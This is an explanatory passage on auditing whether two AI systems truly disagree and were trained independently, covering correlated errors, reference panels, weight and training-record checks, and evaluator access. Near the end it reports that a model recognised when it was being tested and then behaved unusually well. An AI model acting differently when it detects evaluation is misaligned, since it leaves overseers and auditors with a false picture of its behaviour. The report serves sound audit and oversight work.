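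The figure for architecture doesn't isolate the effect of design, because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model usually share its weights and training data as well as its design. The company figure likewise combines the effects of data, design and post-training.

Company, architecture and accuracy are a poor guide to any particular pair because of the unexplained variation. The clearest example is the pair mentioned at the start, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no declared relationship. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of those (99.87%). Two Llama models with a known relationship agreed on 97% of their joint errors. Text-unicorn and Palmyra could share weights, one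 service could have passed questions to the other, or someone could have saved one set of answers under two names. An auditor who finds a pair like this should go back to the checks on which model is answering.

Shared judgments can have serious effects on people. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. Even when the firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but applying to 20 firms clearly didn't give them 20 independent chances.

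Political scientists who use models to label texts face the same problem. In one dataset examined in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), both models in a pair mislabelled 52% of the texts that at least one of them mislabelled. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 13%.

### Correlated forecasts

Researchers can also compare models' forecasts with actual outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise".

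Spiro warns that the models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. All three models were correct and more than 95% confident on 154 questions (27.1%), which Spiro treats as probable leaks. Excluding these questions raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. But this check can't detect outcomes that only one or two of the models had learned.

Spiro's definition of error is a bigger problem, because it includes the outcome in both models' errors. Suppose two people each write down a random number between 0 and 1 without reading the questions. When an event happens, both errors are negative, and when it doesn't, both are positive. If half the events happened, the two people's errors would have a correlation of 0.75, even though their forecasts were unrelated.

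The reported correlations are weak evidence that the models' errors share a common cause. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work, but a fair comparison would need the same questions and the same definition of error. The résumé study has a similar weakness, since any mistake in a human rating affects the measured errors of both models.

An auditor can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Some of the remaining correlation will be legitimate, because two good forecasters will both give a low probability to an unlikely event. Spiro suggests overlapping data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes of the shared errors, but says the study can't separate them.

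### Why leading models can still differ so often

These results are compatible with Yang and Wang's finding that leading models differ on 16% to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions. In the 1,000-item example, A and B differ on 22.6% of items, which is within that range, and still give the same wrong answer on 60% of the items they both get wrong.

The two studies use different baselines. Yang and Wang compared the disagreement rate with zero because they wanted to know whether models with similar scores are interchangeable. *Correlated Errors* compared agreement on errors with chance to test whether models err independently. On questions with ten options, two unrelated models that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on about half. A disagreement rate of 38% is well below that, but still much too high to treat the models as interchangeable.

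### Shared errors that come from the test

Before attributing shared errors to shared training, the auditor should check whether the test caused them. Some may be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical model of item difficulty and model ability to flag suspicious items in published tests. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

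*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) concerns items on which two models agreed with each other but not with the human label. The task was to decide whether a summary was faithful to its source. After two people re-examined a selection of these items, the models' measured accuracy rose by 2 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

How the auditor runs the test can also make answers related. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that a single model's errors on different questions became related when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly because of one small model. The auditor should therefore vary the worked examples and rotate the answer options.

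*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) shows how hard it is to trace shared errors to shared data. Four models from four companies answered 3,000 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. Across ten question types, the error patterns of any two models correlated at 0.85 to 0.98. Fukui attributes this to the text that all the developers trained on.

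That may be correct, but the study did not vary the training data. Two systems that both get a yes/no question wrong must give the same wrong answer, so the match adds no evidence. Questions about whether a script is used for religion account for 44% of the 172 errors, and the models may have applied a broader meaning of "used for religion" than the one in the answer key. Without those questions, the average correlation was still 0.87, but with only nine types of question, some of the others could have similar problems.

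### Experiments that vary data and design separately

Released models usually differ in both data and design, so comparing them can't show whether data or design causes their shared errors. Researchers need models that differ in only one respect. They have mostly made such comparisons with image-recognition networks, which are cheaper to train than large language models.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50, a common network trained on ordinary photographs, with two other networks. One is VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs. The other is a ResNet-50 trained on photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. The table gives the error consistency of each pair on five kinds of altered image.

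| Test images | Same data, different architecture | Same architecture, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Painting style | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edges only | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Shape of one object, texture of another | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Changing the data made the networks' errors less alike than changing the architecture did, although the difference was small for silhouettes. But the change in data was extreme, because the second ResNet-50 never saw a photograph with its normal textures. Training data from two companies that collect text from the web would differ much less. The second network may also have been much more accurate on some of the tests, which would lower the highest possible error consistency.

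Architecture had more effect when it restricted what the network could learn. Error consistency was 0.41 to 0.68 between ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which has a very different but flexible design. It was 0.14 to 0.44 between ResNet-50 and BagNet-9, a much more restricted network.

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) tested more kinds of change. They compared a base network with dozens of others, mostly of similar accuracy, and counted the images that only one network in each pair got right. This number was lowest when only the random start differed. It rose when the researchers changed the training settings, and rose further with a new architecture, a new training objective and a new dataset. The most different models tended to have both a new objective and a new dataset, so the experiment doesn't fully separate those two effects.

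It also matters whether models learn from the same examples or only from similar ones. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) used data such as census records to compare small classifiers trained on identical records with others trained on separate samples of the same population. The classifiers that shared records were generally more alike in how they treated people. Two developers who separately collect the same kind of text may therefore end up with less similar models than two who buy the same collection.

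The evidence on language models is more limited. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models, using three architectures and six random seeds, for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. Models with the same seed saw the same text in the same order. The probabilities that any two models gave to words in ordinary sentences correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

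The correlation reached this level after 80 of 4,000 training steps, when the models had learned little beyond how common each word is and which words tend to follow others. Those regularities hold in almost any large collection of English text, so the correlation doesn't mean the models would give the same answers to hard questions.

Architecture can strongly affect how a model uses the text in its prompt. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares Pythia, a family of transformers (the design behind most current language models), with Mamba, a family with a different design. The researchers inserted a false statement, such as the wrong capital of a country, into a text and then asked about that fact. Pythia models repeated the falsehood on 94% to 98% of items and Mamba models on 47% to 64%, depending on where the statement appeared in the text.

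This suggests that two transformers from unrelated companies could both accept a false statement in an advertisement, while a model with another architecture would more often reject it. But this evidence comes from small research models, and post-training may change how readily a model accepts what it reads.

On the whole, these experiments suggest that sharing training data increases the similarity of models' errors more than an ordinary difference in architecture reduces it. None of them isolates the effect of similar post-training or of training on text written by other models.

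### Comparing A and B with a reference panel

Even unrelated models share many errors, so the auditor needs a more realistic baseline than chance. One such baseline is a reference panel of other models, from different developers and about as accurate as A and B, that answer the same items under the same conditions. The auditor calculates the same measure for every pair in the panel and compares the result for A and B with theirs.

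Suppose the panel has ten models from ten developers, each right on 75% to 80% of the 1,000 items. If the 45 possible pairs give the same wrong answer on 50% to 68% of the items they both get wrong, the 60% for A and B is ordinary. If the range is only 35% to 48%, A and B probably have more in common than the panel's pairs do, and the auditor should look again for common ancestry, copied outputs or an unusual shared source of data.

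A panel allows for difficult items, tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys, because these affect every pair of models. It works only if its models match A and B in accuracy. More accurate models share more errors, so a panel of weaker models would make two strong systems look suspiciously alike. If the task has no answer key, the auditor can use the conflict rate instead and choose models that accept about as many advertisements as A and B do.

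The auditor should compare more than one pair of models, because similarity varies a lot between pairs. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems, and the correlation between two models' right-or-wrong results ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. Some models in the comparison panel may also be related without anyone knowing, as text-unicorn and Palmyra may be. The auditor should report the median and range of similarity across pairs, and investigate any pair with unusually high or low similarity.

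The 45 pairs come from only ten models, so they provide much less information than 45 independent observations would. Because the panel models also learned from the public web, a panel can show that A and B are no more alike than is usual for such models, but not that they are independent.

### New items and private items

Two systems may give the same answer because the test item was in both training sets. To avoid this, the auditor can use items written after both training cut-offs, when the developers stopped collecting data. The regulator's auditor could choose advertisements that first appeared after the later cut-off and turn off web search for both systems.

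Cut-off dates are often uncertain. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, had to estimate two of them from release notes. They gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, some settled by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025. They treat the later questions as new to all six models. But they list three of the Claude models as having cut-offs in July 2025 or later, so those models may have learned some of the outcomes.

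The average correlation between two models' squared errors was higher on the newer questions (0.62) than on the older ones (0.42). The researchers found that the Claude models had converged on similar cautious forecasts. If two models both answer 30% whenever they don't know, both will have a small error when the event doesn't happen and a large one when it does. Models can therefore guess alike even on new questions, where they can't recall the same answer.

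Private items, which the auditor writes and never publishes, don't depend on cut-off dates. An expert needs to check the answers, and people should write the items because a model's drafts could introduce that model's habits. The provider may keep the questions it receives and train on them later, so the auditor should write fresh items for each new version of a system.

Comparing results on public and private items can show how much of the similarity comes from memorised tests. Suppose that, among the questions both A and B get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 80% of the time on a public test and 60% of the time on private items, while the panel's median is about 60% on both. The extra agreement on the public test probably came from something A and B had both learned about that test. Without the panel, the auditor couldn't rule out that the private items had less tempting wrong options.

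### Asking what the developers trained on

The auditor can ask both developers which web collections, licensed archives and purchased datasets they used, which other models generated any of the training text, and whether the same contractor supplied the people who rated the answers. Even a partial reply may reveal a common source that no test of the answers would identify.

A source that appears on both lists could have caused a shared error, but the lists alone don't show that it did. Two lists with no names in common are weak evidence that the training data was separate, because the same article can reach two developers through different collections.

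The auditor can search for text that may have caused a particular shared error. Michaelov and colleagues used infini-gram, a tool that counts how often a sequence of words appears in a large text collection. If A and B cite the same non-existent advertising rule, and the rule appears on hundreds of pages in a public collection, shared data is a plausible explanation. If the search finds nothing, the rule may still have come from a collection that neither developer has disclosed.

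## What an outside auditor can and cannot establish

An auditor who asks a developer what data it used for training can only report the developer's answer, unless the developer also lets the auditor inspect its records. The table shows what an auditor can learn about each half of the claim at six levels of access.

| Access | Is the difference real? | Are the systems independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Can confirm that two products differ for their users, but not whether the models, the operators' instructions or the search tools cause it | Indistinguishable answers suggest one model behind both products; different answers leave the question open |
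| Programming interface | Can confirm or refute a disagreement between two named versions, if the providers really serve those versions | Unusually similar errors are a reason to look further |
| Answer probabilities | Also shows how close each system came to giving the other answer | With a developer's ordered training data, or an earlier version of a suspected student model, can find evidence against independence |
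| Weights | Lets another team repeat the comparison after the provider withdraws the service | Can refute independence by finding common ancestry; leaves copied outputs and shared data open |
| Training records | Can help explain a difference, but adds little on whether it exists | Can refute independence by revealing a common base model, teacher or dataset; can confirm it only as far as the records are complete |
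| Staff and premises | Can confirm which model the service runs | Can expose gaps in the records; leaves open any source that nobody recorded |

An auditor needs little access to show that A and B differ. A programming interface (API) lets software send questions straight to a model, so the auditor can usually choose the version, write the instructions and run every check on repetition, wording and scoring. More access mainly helps the auditor test the claim that A and B were trained independently.

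An API may not give the answers that ordinary users get. In February 2026, Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before it published fact checks on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. It used APIs because it couldn't tell which versions people were using in apps or online. OpenAI objected that API access was not the typical consumer experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them.

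Google's retest is weak evidence of what the website would have answered at first. Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact checks were probably already online, and some chatbots had given corrected answers that cited those articles. But the objection to using the API is fair. An auditor should test the product itself to support a claim about it, but should use the API, and say so, if the claim is about the model.

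Some outside testers receive a different system from the one the public uses. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its released models come with programs that block prohibited cyber activity, while some organisations test pre-release models with reduced safeguards. If a safeguard blocks system A's answer to a question that system B answers, the products differ, though the underlying models might have given the same answer.

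Access to the weights solves part of this problem. The auditor can run the model directly and use it as the trusted copy in a test of the public service. Without that test, a developer could hand over one model's weights and serve another undetected.

### Refuting independence and proving it

If a sound weight test shows that B descends from A, the claim that they are independent is false, whatever other tests show. If the test finds no sign of descent, the claim could still be false in ways the test does not check.

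Independence is defined as the absence of any common cause, so an auditor can refute it by finding one. Proving it would mean ruling out every common cause, including some that nobody has thought to test for.

More tests of the same kind don't help an auditor rule out a connection that those tests can't detect. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that A and B share weights and a separate 30% suspicion that one learned from the other's answers. If a weight test that catches 99% of related models and rarely gives false alarms finds nothing, the probability of shared weights falls to about 0.25%. The probability that one learned from the other's answers stays at 30%, even after nine more weight tests.

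An outside auditor can confirm that two systems disagree. If A and B conflict on an advertisement in repeated runs and under every reasonable wording, they disagree about at least that advertisement, however often they agree about others. The auditor cannot confirm that the systems are independent, only report that attempts to refute their independence failed.

A positive result must be reliable. An auditor who runs 20 separate tests on unrelated systems, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The strict threshold recommended earlier therefore matters here too.

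All large language models have something in common, so someone might object that full independence is a useless standard. For a regulator deciding whether to use B to check A, comparing them with a reference panel is more useful. But this offers less protection than full independence would, because A and B can look typical of the panel and still be wrong on the same questions.

### Whether full training records would settle the matter

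A developer might offer to prove independence by opening its full training records. Ideally, these would include the random starting weights, the training code, every batch of data in order, copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), and the name of any other model whose answers the developer used.

Training records from both developers would establish much more than tests of the systems' answers can. Tracing systems A and B back to separately drawn starting weights would rule out common ancestry, but the auditor would still have to trust that the records were authentic and complete.

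To test authenticity, the auditor can load a checkpoint, train it on the batches that the records list next, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The match may be only approximate, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The auditor can also use the training-order test described earlier.

An auditor would find it harder to check whether the developer disclosed all the training data. Repeating the whole training run would take about as much computing as the original, so the auditor would probably repeat only a sample. If a developer hid extra data in one of 200 segments of the run, an auditor who repeated ten segments at random would miss it 95% of the time.

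Even honest and complete records leave out what the developer doesn't know. They may list a web page's address and collection date without showing whether a person or a third model wrote the text. A contractor may also have sold the developer chatbot-written examples as human work. If the other developer's data included text from the same chatbot, an auditor would not find the connection in either set of records.

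The auditor would also need to compare two confidential collections of training documents. Each developer could give a neutral third party hashes of its documents, and the third party could count the matches without reading the text. But the same article produces a different hash if the web page's menu or date differs, so the developers would first have to clean their text in the same way. To find out whether the shared documents caused a particular error, someone would have to train a model without them.

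Published descriptions are far less detailed than this. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the training data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The description lists public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and contractors, data from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. Two developers could publish the same list whether their datasets were identical or shared almost no documents.

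### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact's October 2026 report shows how much an outsider can learn by collecting answers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and reports that the ten weeks of daily questions began in mid-July. Full Fact's staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, judging whether they were accurate, up to date, consistent, and open about sources and uncertainty, and whether they handled civic questions responsibly. The report's appendix contains the questions, Full Fact's benchmark answers and the full analysis.

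The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but some answers changed from day to day. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several gave 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The women's team won the European Championship in both years, so both answers were apparently about that team, and 2022 was out of date. Someone who asked two of the chatbots once each could have reported a disagreement that disappeared the next day.

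In one case, Full Fact could work out the cause of an error from the answer. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Full Fact found that this was the total up to 1 August, 14,526, minus the 2,316 arrivals in July. Gemini had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August itself. Most wrong answers don't show their cause this clearly.

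An outside auditor who asks a chatbot the same question about a trophy once a day usually can't tell why the answer changed. The provider may have updated the model, the search tool may have found a different page, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. Asking several times each day would help identify chance variation, but the auditor still couldn't easily distinguish a new model from new search results.

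The number and choice of questions also limit what the study can show about disagreement. If two chatbots conflicted on five of the 22 questions, the 95% interval for their conflict rate would run from about 8% to 45%, even if the questions were a random sample. But Full Fact chose the questions to find weaknesses in the answers, and none of its criteria concerns whether the models are related. Its report is useful evidence of inconsistency and outdated information, but it provides no evidence about whether the models are independent.

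Publishing an audit's results can also change the answers a second team gets. In Full Fact's earlier trial, several chatbots accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and all of them gave the right answer after the fact check appeared. If two chatbots agree because both found that article, the auditor's own work caused the agreement. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the project's results in full, which lets others check the marking. Any repeat would need questions held back from publication.

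### Other limits on an outside check

A provider can change or withdraw a model before anyone repeats the audit. Full Fact queried ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying a particular version, so a team using the same settings later might test different models. Even if the auditor recorded a dated version, the published result should expire when the provider changes or withdraws that version.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this model, released in September 2025, showed that it recognised the test about 13% of the time in one set of tests, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. Those were tests of its conduct, and a question about a vitamin drink is probably harder to recognise as a test. The auditor should still use items that resemble ordinary requests, in case only one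 of the systems becomes more cautious during the audit.

Confidentiality often prevents readers from checking a result. If an auditor can't release the advertisements or the systems' answers, a second team can't look for scoring errors. The auditor can let the second team inspect this material under a confidentiality agreement, or at least publish the conflicts item by item with the sensitive text removed.

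An auditor cannot tell from overall scores how often two systems disagree. The start-up Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and had its own AI model grade the answers. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did. If each chatbot answered the same number of these questions, the other three averaged about 31%. For Grok and a chatbot with that average, the share of questions on which exactly one of them made an error could be anywhere from 21% to 83%. An auditor would need the individual answers to narrow that range. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data.

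### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for payment or access has a reason to avoid conclusions the company dislikes. In an audit of independence, the auditor can avoid such conclusions without falsifying anything, by choosing tests that are unlikely to find a relation between the systems and reporting that the systems passed them all.

The direction of an audit's bias depends on the client. A company that sells system B as a check on system A wants the two to look independent, and so does a developer accused of copying a rival. A fact-checking company benefits if leading models disagree. Where it can, a regulator should therefore choose the auditor. The auditor should name the tests and their detection rates before running them, and disclose who paid for the audit and who could block publication.

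A developer that chooses its own reviewer doesn't always get a favourable review. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses AI systems, used non-public material from Anthropic to review part of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that a survey about the model's use provided little evidence about the overall risk. These problems with the report don't show that the risk was high.

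### Auditors' access in late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to the idea. These are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as replying that "we will do the same".

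By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and equipment at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they had roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing the withheld information.

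Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started in this tier. If an evaluator on these terms publishes nothing, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or lacked permission. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

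Even METR's access excludes the models' architecture, which an audit of independence would need. Customer data and legally privileged information are also off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, although it generally tries to share this information when there is a strong enough reason. The evaluators work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

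These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they make it harder to compare developers and so to find shared design, one of the common causes the auditor is looking for. If METR also had a team inside OpenAI, the two teams would need permission to compare what they had learned. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues more generally that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

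Some government testers also have access that developers grant voluntarily. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government teams access to its systems at several stages of development. These teams' expertise is mainly in national security, including cyberattacks. A government team that tests several companies' models could ask them all the same questions, but it would need each developer's cooperation to compare the models' training records.

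Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the law or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It could use these powers to evaluate models from two developers, but they aren't meant for settling whether the models are independent, and a private auditor can't use them.

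American proposals have addressed other parts of the problem. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can help a regulator find an auditor, but it doesn't give the auditor access to two companies' records. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. These proposals concern the risks of developing powerful AI, not comparisons between two developers' models.

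An auditor of a cross-developer claim therefore still depends on both companies' consent for anything beyond their public services and published weights.

### A model audit statement

The statement should specify which half of the claim each result supports. In the illustrative example below, both developers allowed the regulator's auditor to inspect their weights. If either had refused, the fourth sentence would say that the auditor could not test for common ancestry.

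> In November 2026 we compared System A (version dated 3 August) with System B (version dated 15 September), running each five times on 250 advertisements that we had held back from a random sample of last year's complaints. The systems conflicted in 20% of comparisons, while A conflicted with itself in 3% and B with itself in 5%, so the excess disagreement was 16 percentage points (95% interval: 11 to 21). The excess stayed above our threshold of 10 points when we changed the wording and layout. We found no evidence of shared weights (matched-unit test, p = 0.41), and the answers from both public services were consistent with the weights we inspected. We have not ruled out that the systems were trained on each other's answers, share training data or have similar designs. This statement applies only to these versions and expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if either provider changes or withdraws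 one of them.
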